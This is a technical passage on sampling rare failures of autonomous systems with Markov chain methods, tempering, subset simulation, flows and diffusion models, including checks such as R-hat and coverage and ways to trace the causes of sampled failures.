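Reinforcement learning can search for a chain's starting point one time step at a time. In a 2025 workshop paper from NASA, *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino use adaptive stress testing for this. The failing sequence their learner finds becomes the first state of a random-walk Metropolis chain.

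In Lipkis and Agogino's first test, a drone flies for five seconds while its altitude changes every second by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 1 metre. It fails if it drops more than 15 metres, which has a probability μ of 9.852 × 10⁻¹². The learner searched for failures over 100,000 episodes and could choose only the simulator's random seeds. They then ran a 1,000-step chain on each of 10,000 smoothed targets of randomly chosen steepness, and combined the average distances to failure into an estimate of ln μ. The estimate was −25.48, and the true value is −25.34. The whole procedure took about 10⁷ rollouts, whereas direct sampling would need about 10¹¹ to find one failure.

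The standard error was 0.575, or a factor of 1.8 in μ, but it is hard to trust because the estimate has infinite variance. The formula rarely draws very gentle penalties but gives them enormous weight. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates were too high by about 0.7 standard errors on average, as expected if most runs miss those rare large terms.

The second test is a multirotor that hovers in the middle of a square while noise pushes it around. Its controller corrects the larger of the two position errors, but a sign error in the code switches off the correction along both diagonals. A learner trained on about 10,000 rollouts found these diagonal corridors, and a chain of 10⁷ steps then sampled failures along them. Direct sampling with the same number of rollouts found none. The chain's samples still showed some asymmetries from the learned start. By symmetry, each of the four diagonal arms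 should hold a quarter of the failures, but Lipkis and Agogino don't report the shares.

Their choice of candidate probably contributes to the slow mixing. Each step adds a complete draw from the nominal distribution to the current sequence, which is far too large a move for long runs. When the chain is at the most likely failure, it accepts about one in 70 candidates with the drone's five disturbances. It would accept about one in 10¹⁶ with the 100 gusts of the running example. The learned start would work equally well with a Crank–Nicolson chain. It can also be reused when the noise model changes slightly, because only the chain has to run again.

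### Why independent chains get the proportions wrong

The usual way to find several failure modes is to run many chains from different starting points. This can find the modes, but the number of chains that end up in each one depends on where the chains started, not on how likely the mode is.

Suppose the running example now fails at z ≥ 4 or z ≤ −4.5, so that the margin is the smaller of 4 − z and 4.5 + z. The failure probability is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. The positive mode is 9.3 times as likely as the negative one, so it contains 90% of the failures. Ten chains start from ordinary runs and follow the margin downwards. About 60% of starts are above z = −0.25, and chains that start there mostly go to the positive mode, while the rest mostly go to the negative one. There is a 20% chance that the ten chains split exactly five and five, in which case half of the pooled samples come from a mode that contains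 only a tenth of the failures.

With more chains, the split approaches 60 to 40, which is still wrong. Running the chains longer doesn't help unless they can cross between the modes. A mode's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which gradient ascent leads to that mode (Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon, 2025, *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions*). If only 5% of starts lie in a mode's basin, ten chains have a 60% chance of all starting outside it.

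The pendulum results of Delecki and colleagues appear to contain this error. Their Hamiltonian samples had an average log-likelihood of −28.1 for falls in the positive direction and −17.4 for falls in the negative direction. The overall average was −24.7, so about two-thirds of the samples must have been positive falls, as if seven of the ten chains had landed there. Direct Monte Carlo, which has no weighting error, found 30 failures with an average of −18.4. If the averages for each direction also apply to those failures, only about a tenth of them were positive falls, which is a large difference even for a rough comparison.

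Once the chains have found the modes, a tester can add a move that jumps between them. In the altered example, the move could add 0.9 to every gust or subtract 0.9 from every gust, with equal probability, which shifts z by 9. The acceptance rule then corrects the share of time the chain spends in each mode. Jumps from the positive to the negative mode succeed about 10% of the time and jumps back about 92% of the time, so in the long run the chain spends nine-tenths of its time in the positive mode. Each attempt takes one rollout. In a real simulator, however, fluctuations that produce a failure in one mode may not do so in another. The tester can instead draw a fresh sequence near the other mode, but this has the same weakness on long sequences as independence Metropolis.

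### Tempering from the nominal distribution to the target

Tempering starts with an easy distribution and changes it gradually into the difficult one. For failures, the natural starting point is the nominal distribution, and the steepness k of the penalty controls the change:

1. Draw n disturbance sequences from p(x).
2. Increase k a little.
3. Move each sequence with a few steps of a Markov chain whose target is p(x)·exp(−k[m(x)]₊).
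4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k reaches its final value.

Dawson and colleagues use such a schedule in RADIUM to reduce the risk of concentrating on one failure mode. With 100 sequences, 20 increases and 10 moves per sequence after each increase, sampling takes about 20,000 rollouts.

The chains cross easily while k is small. In the altered example, we can calculate how the target divides its probability between the two sides of z = −0.25:

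| Steepness k | Share on the positive side | Density between the modes, relative to the positive peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | about 1 |
| 1 | 66% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 74% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 85% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 90% | 10⁻¹⁵ |

To match these shares, some sequences must move from the negative side to the positive side as k increases. Somewhere between k = 2 and k = 4, these crossings become too rare, and the split hardly changes afterwards. A slow schedule might end with 80% of the sequences in the positive mode, and a fast one with little more than 60%. Tempering therefore improves on independent chains started at full steepness but doesn't remove the weighting error.

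### Resampling through stricter thresholds

Sequential Monte Carlo removes the error by copying some sequences and dropping others. After k increases to k′, the algorithm weights each sequence by exp(−(k′ − k)[m(x)]₊) and draws a new population in proportion to these weights. A side that becomes relatively more likely gains copies, even if no chain can cross. The weights use margins the simulator has already computed, so resampling needs no new rollouts.

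Subset simulation applies the same idea to hard thresholds:

1. Draw N sequences from p(x) and run them.
2. Set a threshold γ so that a fraction ρ of the sequences, for example 10%, have margins of at most γ. Keep these as seeds.
3. From each seed, run a Markov chain that rejects every candidate with a margin above γ, until there are N sequences again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new population until at least a fraction ρ of it fails.

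The product of the fractions kept, including the final fraction that fails, estimates μ. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for ρ. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the altered example needs one nominal population and four more. Each of those four includes 100 seeds that are already simulated, so the total is 1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600 rollouts, and about 350 sequences in the last population fail. Direct sampling needs 28,500 rollouts for one failure. The 350 failures are correlated, since many descend from the same seeds.

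As the threshold tightens, the expected share of seeds on the positive side rises from 74% to 81%, 86% and 89%, and reaches 90% among the failures. Small populations can lose the negative mode by chance. With N = 100, only ten seeds survive each threshold, and on average about one of the last ten is negative. If none are negative, a chain with small steps can't recover the negative mode.

Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, saw such losses with 500 samples per level. The test system had two Gaussian inputs and failed when the absolute value of their product exceeded 15, which gives four equally likely failure modes, one in each quadrant. Of 50 runs, nine found all four modes, 29 found three, 11 found two, and one found a single mode.

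Breitung expected such losses to make the estimate of μ too low. Kanjilal and Bect ran a similar problem 10,000 times, with a product of 12, and found that subset simulation missed modes without underestimating μ. When one of several equal modes disappears by chance, samples from the surviving modes replace the lost ones, so the total stays about right. The estimate of μ can therefore be good even when the samples miss some kinds of failure.

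### Modes that look safe at early thresholds

Subset simulation can also lose a mode systematically, because it ranks sequences by margin long before any of them fails. Suppose the altered example measures the positive side's margin in smaller units, so that the margin is now the smaller of 10·(4 − z) and 4.5 + z. The same runs fail as before, but an ordinary run now appears much closer to failing on the negative side, so the first threshold keeps the lowest tenth of z values. A positive sequence survives only if z is at least 3.68, and a population of 1,000 has an 11% chance of containing such a sequence. Most runs of subset simulation therefore lose the positive mode, which contains 90% of all failures, at the first threshold, and their estimate of μ is about ten times too low. When the population does contain such a sequence, that sequence has over eight times its proper share of the seeds,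 so the estimate tends to be far too high.

A test that Kanjilal and Bect took from Breitung shows the same effect. The system fails when one Gaussian input exceeds 4 or another exceeds 5, and the first condition accounts for 99% of the failure probability. The margin for the first input falls slowly at the start and steeply near failure, and the margin for the second does the opposite. In a typical run with 500 samples per level, all samples moved towards the less likely failure mode from the second level on. Over 10,000 runs, the average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, close to the reference value of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵, but most estimates were far too low. The typical error was a factor of nearly 80, and it was still a factor of five with 4,000 samples per level, or about 29,000 rollouts.

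Breitung gives another example in which only the margin's shape changes, and reports that the estimate drops from 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The printed formula wouldn't have this effect, because the reshaped part of the margin stays the smaller one and still ranks the samples correctly. Multiplying that part by 20 would produce the reported failure.

Kanjilal and Bect address this by dividing the space of disturbances into groups of directions from the origin, called bins, and giving each bin its own threshold. Every bin then keeps about the same fraction of its samples, even if its margins are larger than those elsewhere. With two well-chosen bins and 500 samples per level, the typical error fell from a factor of 80 to a factor of three, using about 4,800 rollouts instead of 4,500. When the bins were poorly chosen, so that one contained the main mode and half of the smaller one, the method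 did no better than ordinary subset simulation. On the problem with four equal modes, it found all four but estimated μ slightly less accurately, because it divided its samples among more thresholds.

The bins are easy to choose in two dimensions, or when engineers already know how the system tends to fail, but dividing a space of 100 gusts by the sign of each gust would give 2¹⁰⁰ bins. Kanjilal and Bect suggest starting with one bin and splitting it when clusters appear among the samples, but they leave this to future work. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) proposes a different modification for cases where the margin's shape keeps the chains from exploring a whole level.

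If an agent has several requirements, a tester can also run subset simulation separately for each, using only that requirement's margin. This prevents a collision margin in metres from dominating a speed margin in kilometres per hour. The computation required grows with the number of requirements, and a run that violates two of them appears in both sets of samples.

### Parallel tempering

Parallel tempering keeps all levels of steepness running at once. One chain has the nominal distribution as its target, one has the final target, and the others have values of k in between. Each iteration has two parts:

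1. Every chain takes a step at its own level. The nominal chain simply draws a new sequence.
2. Neighbouring chains i and j try to swap their current sequences. They do so with probability min{1, exp((k_j − k_i)([m(x_j)]₊ − [m(x_i)]₊))}.

A swap always succeeds if it puts the sequence that is closer to failure at the steeper level. It needs no new rollouts, because both sequences' margins are already known. Through swaps, a sequence can move from the steep levels to the gentle ones, cross to another failure mode there, and return to the steep levels. The swap rule preserves the target distribution at every level, so in the long run the final chain visits the modes in the correct proportions.

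*Non-Reversible Parallel Tempering* (Syed, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues, 2019) analyses how often sequences make a round trip from the nominal level to the target and back. If the algorithm chooses at random between swapping the even-numbered and the odd-numbered pairs, sequences move up and down at random, and adding levels eventually makes round trips rarer. If it strictly alternates between the two, a sequence keeps moving in the same direction until a swap fails. With many levels, round trips then occur at a rate of 1/(2 + 2Λ) per iteration. Λ is approximately the sum of the swap rejection rates between neighbouring levels, and measures how different the nominal distribution is from the target.

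With a limited number of processors, the best number of chains is about 2Λ + 1, and about half the swaps then fail. A round trip takes 2 + 4Λ iterations, and each iteration takes one rollout per chain, so the total is about 2(2Λ + 1)² rollouts. In the altered example with a final k of 10, Λ is about 2.7, which gives six chains and about 80 rollouts per round trip, however many gusts there are. The formula assumes that each chain's margin is independent from one iteration to the next. Crank–Nicolson steps leave successive margins correlated, so a round trip would take more rollouts in practice. In the hardest problem that Syed and colleagues tested, a reconstruction of cancer evolution, Λ was 88, and the same formula gives about 63,000 evaluations per round trip.

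Parallel tempering can still miss a mode that is rare at the gentle levels. With the margin in mixed units, only one nominal draw in 1,600 falls on the side that leads to the positive mode. Six chains use about 10,000 rollouts to produce one such draw, so parallel tempering loses most of its advantage over direct sampling. Łatuszyński and colleagues describe the general problem, in which a narrow mode loses probability as the target becomes flatter. This loss can grow exponentially with dimension. If all modes have similar widths, parallel tempering can mix quickly even in many dimensions.

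According to *Modular Markov chain Monte Carlo with application to multimodal sampling* (2026), tempered sequential Monte Carlo has the same weakness. The paper's method gives each mode a separate weight at each level, so every mode keeps enough samples throughout. The method's starting distribution must cover every possible mode location.

### Chains in warped coordinates

Another approach is to change the coordinates so that the modes lie close together. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network F that turns a vector u of unit Gaussians into a disturbance sequence x = F(u). A tester fits it to failures that other chains have found, then runs a new chain on u. The new chain's target is

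p̃(F(u)) · |det ∂F/∂u|

where the determinant corrects for the way F stretches or compresses volume. The flow needs no rollouts beyond those that produced its training samples, and each step of the new chain takes one rollout. Sinha and colleagues use this kind of warping in neural bridge sampling, their method for estimating μ.

In the altered example, a perfect flow would map the whole failure distribution to a unit Gaussian. Along one direction of u, the negative mode would lie below −1.3 and the positive mode above it. An ordinary Crank–Nicolson step in u can cross that boundary, although the same move in x would change z by at least 8.5.

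The flow doesn't need correctly weighted training samples, because the acceptance rule uses the true target. Suppose the tester fits the flow to ten chains, five in each mode. Each mode then occupies half of the u-space, but the chain accepts only 11% of proposed moves from the positive side to the negative side and all moves in the other direction. This restores the odds of 9.3 to 1 in favor of the positive side.

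The training samples must include every mode. If they contain only positive failures, nothing in training makes the flow assign a likely region of u to the negative ones, and the warped chain may be even less likely to find them than the original chain. A smooth, invertible map also can't split one Gaussian into two separate pieces. A region of safe sequences remains between the modes, and the chain has to jump across it, which works well only if the fitted flow makes that region narrow.

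*Accelerated Parallel Tempering via Neural Transports* (2025) combines learned transformations with parallel tempering and measures performance by the number of round trips. The nominal chain keeps supplying new starting points, so the method depends less on which modes the training samples contained.

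## Checking the samples and reading what they show about the agent

Samples from a Markov chain are guaranteed to follow the right distribution only in the long run, and every real run is finite. Before using the samples, the tester has to check whether the chains explored the whole failure distribution and sampled each part in proportion to its probability. If they did, the tester can use the samples to see how the agent tends to fail and can run further simulations to investigate the causes.

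### Agreement between chains

The usual check is to start several chains in widely separated places and compare their output. The statistic R̂ ("R-hat") compares them on one number at a time, such as the margin or the moment of collision. With N samples per chain, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance between the chains' averages. Then

R̂ = √( [(N − 1)/N · W + V] / W )

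If all chains cover the same distribution, their averages nearly coincide and R̂ is close to 1. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend cutting each chain in half and treating the halves as separate chains, so that a slow drift also raises R̂. They also found that the older version of R̂ missed a chain with a third of the variance of the other three, staying below the traditional limit of 1.1. Their version replaces the values with ranks to limit the influence of extreme values. It also repeats the calculation on each value's distance from the median to detect differences in spread. They advise running at least four chains and using the samples only if R̂ is below 1.01 and the effective sample size is above 400.

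Suppose four chains sample the running example, with two stuck in each failure mode. By the formula above, R̂ is above 20 for z but about 1 for the squared length, because both modes have the same distribution of squared lengths. The tester should therefore check numbers that differ between kinds of failure, such as the direction a pendulum falls. Even this check doesn't help if all four chains land in the same mode, which happens one time in eight here.

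Effective sample size has the same weakness when the tester computes it from one chain. Vehtari and colleagues note that this estimate can be much too high when the modes are far apart. Their own estimate combines all the chains and falls to roughly the number of modes found, which is about two in the example, however long the chains run.

A high R̂ shows that the chains disagree, but it doesn't give the correct weights. Delecki and colleagues don't report R̂ for their 2023 pendulum experiment. If each chain stayed on one side, the averages and spread in their paper imply an R̂ of at least 1.17 for the log-likelihood, far above the recommended limit.

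### Comparison with exact failures

Chains can agree with each other and still all be wrong. Failures found by direct Monte Carlo are an independent check because they are exact draws from the failure distribution. The tester can compare them with the chains' samples on the share of each failure mode, the average log-likelihood or the spread of the margins.

When exact failures take too many rollouts to collect, the tester can run both methods on an easier version of the problem. If the running example failed at |z| ≥ 3 instead of 4, μ would be 0.0027 and 100 exact failures would take about 37,000 rollouts. A sampler that does badly on the easier version is unlikely to work on the real problem, but one that does well may still not work there, because the gap between the modes is wider when failures are rarer.

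The pendulum's 30 direct failures had a higher average log-likelihood than the Hamiltonian samples (−18.4 against −24.7) and a much smaller spread (3.0 against 9.6). If the spread is a standard deviation, the standard error of the direct failures' average is only about 0.5, even with so few of them. The gap of 6.3 between the two averages is more than eleven times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

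Part of the gap probably comes from independent chains giving too much weight to falls in the positive direction, but that can't explain all of it. The chains' average log-likelihoods for the two sides are 10.7 units apart. If true failures had the same two averages, this difference alone would give them a spread of 3.2, even with no variation within each side. The direct failures have a smaller total spread than that. The chains therefore also seem to have sampled failures that were too unlikely within each side, which could happen if they had not finished their burn-in.

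The same table has errors, which are a reason for caution. For the car at the crosswalk, the direct failures have an average log-likelihood of −12.05 and a maximum of −12.35, which is impossible because a maximum can't be lower than the average. For the lunar lander, direct sampling found about one failure, but the table lists a spread of 1.09 and a maximum above the average, while a single failure would have no spread. The car's direct failures are also less likely on average than the chains' failures, the reverse of the pendulum result. The pendulum result would be easy to check, since the code is public and direct sampling is fast enough there.

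Delecki and colleagues (2023) measured diversity with a score based on dispersion. They laid a grid over the space of disturbances and measured the distance d_j from each of n grid points to the nearest sampled failure, capped at the grid spacing g:

C = 1 − (1/n) · Σ_j min(d_j, g)/g

For the pendulum, the 9,800 Hamiltonian samples scored 0.75 and the 30 direct failures scored 0.024. But this score rises with the number of failures. It also rises when samples spread into places where failures almost never occur, so a sampler that spreads too widely can score higher than exact draws.

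### A diffusion model judged against true failures

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) gives the most thorough comparison with true failures. Its method, DiFS, uses a diffusion model instead of a Markov chain. Training repeatedly shrinks each disturbance sequence slightly and adds Gaussian noise, using the same formula as the Crank–Nicolson move, until only noise remains. A neural network learns to reverse these steps. The network also takes a margin as an input, so the tester can request sequences that come a certain distance from failure.

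The network has to generate most of its own training data:

1. Draw 10,000 sequences from p(x), simulate them, and train the network on the sequences and their margins.
2. Set a threshold so that a fraction α of the sequences have margins at or below it. The paper uses α = 0.5 for most systems.
3. Request 10,000 new sequences with margins spread evenly between the threshold and failure. Simulate them and add them to the stored data.
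4. Lower the threshold to fit the new sequences, and train again on the stored sequences closest to failure.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches failure.

Subset simulation tightens its thresholds in a similar way, but its chains have an acceptance rule that preserves the target distribution. DiFS has no acceptance rule or importance weights, so nothing in the procedure corrects the network if it generates some failures too often or too rarely. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether its samples follow the failure distribution.

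For the test, the team collected 1,000 true failures of each system:

| System | Random inputs | Failure probability | Direct rollouts | Days of sampling | DiFS rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional toy | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁷ | 0 | 50,000 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁷ | 3.5 | 50,000 |
| Car at an intersection | 96 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁶ | 4.2 | 100,000 |
| Lander missing its pad | 400 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁹ | 520 | 100,000 |
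| F-16 ground avoidance | 1,200 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁷ | 4.7 | 100,000 |

The probability given here for the toy problem is the exact value, because the paper's figure is about ten times too high. The 520 days for the lander are core-days, which works out to about 11 hours on one processor core per failure.

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues compared the sampled trajectories with the true ones using two scores, density and coverage, from *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020). Both scores use a ball around each true failure, whose radius is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other true failures. Coverage is the fraction of balls that contain at least one sampled failure. Density is the average number of balls that a sampled failure falls into, divided by k.

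Exact draws have an expected density of 1. Their expected coverage is slightly below 1, because a ball contains no sampled failures when the k points nearest its centre are all true failures. With equal numbers of true and sampled failures, the probability of this is about (½)ᵏ. DiFS used k = 5, so the expected coverage of exact draws would be about 0.969.

On the F-16, DiFS had a coverage of 0.981, about as high as exact draws would score, and more than 66% of its samples failed. On all five systems, it beat both baselines, adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method with a mixture of two Gaussians, on density and coverage. Both baselines had coverage below 0.5 on the toy problem, the pendulum and the lander. A high share of adaptive stress testing's samples on the lander also failed, but they mostly repeated one kind of failure.

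The baselines did not include a Markov chain. The paper argues that black-box chains perform poorly in high dimensions and cites the 2023 experiments, where the black-box chain was particle Gibbs. Subset simulation with Crank–Nicolson moves would be a stronger baseline. With 100,000 rollouts on the F-16, it could use populations of 27,000, and about 3,000 sequences in the last population would fail. Nobody has shown whether those failures would match the true ones better than the diffusion model's do.

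### What density and coverage leave out

Neither score changes much when a sampler gives the failure modes the wrong weights. In the altered running example, failures occur at z ≥ 4 or z ≤ −4.5, and the positive mode holds 90% of them. A sampler that is perfect within each mode but draws half its samples from each would give the rare mode five times its proper weight. Its expected density would still be exactly 1, because the balls of the two modes don't overlap, and its expected coverage would be 0.90 instead of 0.97.

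The DiFS toy problem has two equally likely modes, and the model's coverage there was 0.839. An otherwise perfect sampler would get that score if it put only 13% of its samples in one mode. DiFS may have lost coverage in another way, but the score can't rule out such an imbalance. Measuring the share of samples in each mode would be a more direct check.

In many dimensions, the wrong samples can even score well. A sampler that only alternated between the two most likely failures of the original running example (a constant push of +0.4 or −0.4) would have a coverage near 1 and a density near 100. These sequences lack the usual fluctuations, so they lie closer to almost every true failure than other true failures do. DiFS computed its scores on the agent's trajectories, where many fluctuations average out, so the effect is probably weaker there.

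In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested these and other scores on simple cases with known answers. In some high-dimensional tests, density rose to about 200 although the samples were no better. None of the scores reliably detected a large difference in one dimension when many others were identical, and a fault in a single sensor reading could look like this. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current score of this kind can establish whether a sampler is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another.

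*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) reports less uniform results from a later experiment on a four-way intersection. The team trained a diffusion model for each direction another car could come from. For one direction, they needed 707 million direct simulations to collect 1,028 failures. The models' density ranged from 0.87 to 0.96, but their coverage ranged from 0.43 to 0.90 and their failure share from 0.5% to 21%. The cross-entropy method found no failures in the rarest scenario and had lower density and coverage in the others. Plots of the trajectories were more informative than these scores, showing that the cross-entropy method produced too many of some rare collisions and missed some common ones. This comparison had no Markov chain baseline either.

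*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) also uses density and coverage to check whether smaller models sample failures as well as the diffusion models they imitate.

### Comparing sampled runs with ordinary ones

Once the samples pass the checks, the tester can look for features that failures share. A feature is informative only if it is more common among failures than among ordinary runs. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

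P(failure | feature) / μ = P(feature | failure) / P(feature)

The tester can estimate the right side from only the sampled failures and a batch of ordinary disturbance sequences, which shows how much a feature raises the risk without knowing μ. In the running example, 6.4% of failures have a first gust stronger than 2 in either direction, against 4.6% of ordinary runs. Such a gust raises the failure probability by only about 40%, so an engineer would be mistaken to blame it for the failure.

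In *RoCUS* (Robot Controller Understanding via Sampling), Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020) used this kind of comparison to study robot controllers. The random inputs describe the task, such as the positions of obstacles or of the target, and a Metropolis–Hastings chain samples tasks that are likely and that produce a chosen behaviour. If b measures the behaviour and b\* is the value of interest, the weight is a Gaussian in b − b\* with standard deviation σ. The tester chooses a fraction α, and the method sets σ so that this fraction of ordinary runs lies within √3·σ of b\*, which means that changing the units of b doesn't affect the samples.

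In the first test, a robot crossed an arena from the lower left to the upper right. Zhou and colleagues sampled obstacle layouts in which it stayed as close as possible to a straight line, then mapped where obstacles were more or less common than usual. For a conventional path planner, the samples showed an open diagonal corridor, as expected. A neural network trained to imitate the planner mostly passed to the left of the obstacles. Many independent restarts gave the same result, so an unlucky chain is an unlikely explanation. Since the network's architecture treats left and right alike, the bias had to come from its training data or the training process.

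The network also drove very close to obstacles. It was trained on the planner's paths, which smoothing had pulled tightly around corners. Driving this close could be dangerous on a real robot with imprecise motors, and success rates alone wouldn't have revealed it.

The second test used a robot arm with seven joints, which had to reach under a table divider. One controller often got stuck. Zhou and colleagues sampled the targets it came closest to reaching, and all of them were on the left. The arm's joints leave it less room to move on the right, where it caught on the divider. Zhou and colleagues then made the controller keep a greater distance from the divider, and in new samples it reached targets on both sides.

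Keeping the k most extreme of N random runs is simpler than running a chain. When Zhou and colleagues tried this, a small N didn't reveal the corridor, and a large N gave nearly identical examples around the single most extreme case. But the behaviours they studied were fairly common, so their experiments don't show how well the chain would find rare failures.

### What the sampled failures showed

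In the 2023 experiments, the pendulum fell in both directions. It fell more directly in the negative direction, and paused before some of the positive falls. The negative falls also had a higher average log-likelihood, and Delecki and colleagues suggest that the controller may be better at resisting disturbances in the positive direction. Average log-likelihood is weak evidence for this, because many moderately likely failures in one direction can be more probable in total than a few very likely ones in the other.

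A mirror test would give better evidence. The tester reverses every torque in a sampled failure and runs the simulator again. Reversal leaves the probability of the sequence unchanged, because the torques have a symmetric distribution. Write f₋ for the fraction of negative falls that become positive falls when reversed, and f₊ for the fraction of positive falls that become negative. The reversible falls on both sides must have the same total probability, so

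P(positive fall) / P(negative fall) = f₋ / f₊

For example, if 10% of negative falls and 90% of positive falls survive reversal, positive falls are one-ninth as likely as negative ones. The samples only have to be correct within each side, so the test also corrects the weighting error that arises when chains never cross between the sides.

In the lander's most likely failure mode, small negative errors in measured altitude early in the descent make the lander's altitude estimate slightly too low. Larger positive errors then make the estimate too high, and the controller doesn't increase thrust at the critical moment. An engineer who looked only at the size of the errors would miss the importance of their order.

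The car at the crosswalk usually hit the pedestrian because sensor noise caused errors in its estimate of the pedestrian's distance or speed. In other samples the pedestrian changed course. In extreme cases the car had stopped before the crosswalk and the pedestrian walked into it. The simulator counts this as a collision, but better braking wouldn't have prevented it.

Such cases can be separated by checking whether another policy could have avoided the collision. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts the simulation one minimum reaction time before the failure and runs it with a modified planner. If no modification helps, the paper treats the failure as irrelevant to the planner's design. Restarting much earlier could change the whole encounter, but restarting this late can label a collision unavoidable when the planner's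 mistake was to approach too fast ten seconds before.

If the team decides that a collision with a stationary car shouldn't count as a failure, it can discard the samples with such collisions instead of running new chains. The remaining samples follow the failure distribution under the narrower definition, because their relative probabilities are unchanged.

### Disturbance patterns and clusters

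Thousands of sequences with hundreds of entries each are too many to read one by one, so Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues summarise them with principal disturbance patterns, or "eigendisturbances". They compute these with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the samples vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction is itself a disturbance sequence, so the tester can plot it against time.

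In the running example, the first pattern is a constant push at every step. Failures have a variance of about 17.9 in that direction and 1 in every other, because half of them lie far to one side and half far to the other. If the chains have found only the positive mode, all the samples have nearly the same total push, so the variance in that direction is only 0.05 and the pattern that causes the failures ranks last out of 100. The average of the samples still shows the push, at 0.42 per gust compared with zero in ordinary runs. A tester should therefore look at the average as well as the principal patterns, separately for each kind of failure.

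Clustering divides the samples into those kinds. A standard method such as k-means assigns each sample to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The choice of data to cluster matters more than the algorithm. Two collisions can have the same cause but very different disturbance sequences if the decisive sensor error comes at step 30 in one and step 40 in the other. It helps to align the runs at the moment of failure, or to cluster on physical quantities such as the speed and direction of impact. Some researchers now use multimodal language models to group failure trajectories and describe each group for an engineer to review.

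A cluster may not be a failure mode in the strict sense, because clustering can also split a continuous range of failures. The tester should count how many samples in each cluster came from each chain. If a cluster came entirely from one chain, its size mostly reflects where that chain started. When the weights are correct, a cluster's share multiplied by μ is the probability of that kind of failure in operation.

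### Re-running a failure with one disturbance reset

A pattern common among failures may have nothing to do with their cause. To check, the tester can take a failing sequence, set one component to zero and run the simulator again. For the lander, the tester could remove all the altitude noise but keep the errors in speed and rotation. If the landing is now safe, the altitude noise was necessary for that failure. The tester can also keep the altitude noise and remove the errors in speed and rotation. If the lander still crashes, the altitude noise was sufficient.

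Several components can be necessary at once. In the running example, a failing run typically exceeds the threshold by only 0.2, and resetting any one of about 20 of its 100 gusts would make it safe, so it isn't useful to call any one of them the cause. Resetting either half of the run would also almost always prevent the failure, though neither half alone would usually be enough to cause it. This supports the conclusion from the average that the failure comes from many small pushes.

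Zero can also be an unrealistic value for a whole component, because real sensors always have some noise. The tester can instead redraw the component about 20 times from its nominal distribution, conditioning on the other disturbances if it is correlated with them, and count how often the run still fails. In an unstable simulation, such as dense traffic, almost any early change may prevent the collision by chance. As a control, the tester can redraw an unrelated component at the same time step. If that prevents the failure just as often, the original result is only weak evidence for the suspected cause.

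*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) presents DeCaF, a framework that automates part of this work by searching for changes to a failing run's inputs that would have prevented the failure. The method in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a third of its simulation runs to find the elements that were necessary for the failure, then searches for a safe version of the scenario by changing only those elements. The paper compares the method with DeCaF under limits of 100 to 400 runs, so a tester would probably apply the method to only a few representatives of each cluster.

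Resetting a disturbance shows which input led to the failure, but the engineer also needs to know which part of the agent handled that input badly. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) replaces the output of one driving component at a time with an idealised substitute, which is possible because the simulator has the true state of the world. If replacing a component's output removes the violation, that component was responsible. In the paper's tests, the method identified the right component every time and the right individual message in more than 98% of cases.

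### When the frequencies have to be right

A tester can draw some of these conclusions from a single sample, even if the chains mixed badly:

| Conclusion | What the samples must provide |
|---|---|
| The agent can fail in this way | One failing sequence |
| This sensor error was necessary for this failure | One failing sequence and some re-runs |
| Positive falls often begin with a hesitation | Correct frequencies within that failure mode |
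| Most failures involve altitude noise | Correct frequencies across all modes |
| One side of the controller is weaker | Correct weights for both sides, or a mirror test |
| Other kinds of failure are rare | Chains that move between all modes |

The pedestrian who walks into a stopped car and the lander's misleading sequence of altitude errors are both valid findings, however often the chains produced them. But calling that sequence the most common cause of hard landings would require correct frequencies, which the 2023 experiment didn't establish. A team also needs correct frequencies if it uses cluster sizes to decide what to fix first.

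The effective sample size determines how precisely the samples estimate the frequency of each kind of failure. With 400 effectively independent failures, a cluster that holds 10% of the distribution will make up about 7% to 13% of the samples. If a kind of failure doesn't appear among the 400, it makes up less than about 0.75% of all failures, at 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the chains move between modes.

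## Repairing the agent's policy with sampled failures

Sampled failures can also serve as training data. The tester adjusts the policy parameters θ until the agent survives the failing sequences, hoping it will then fail less often in operation. This can backfire if the samples cover only some of the agent's failures, or if the new policy fails on sequences the old one survived.

### Overfitting and stale failures

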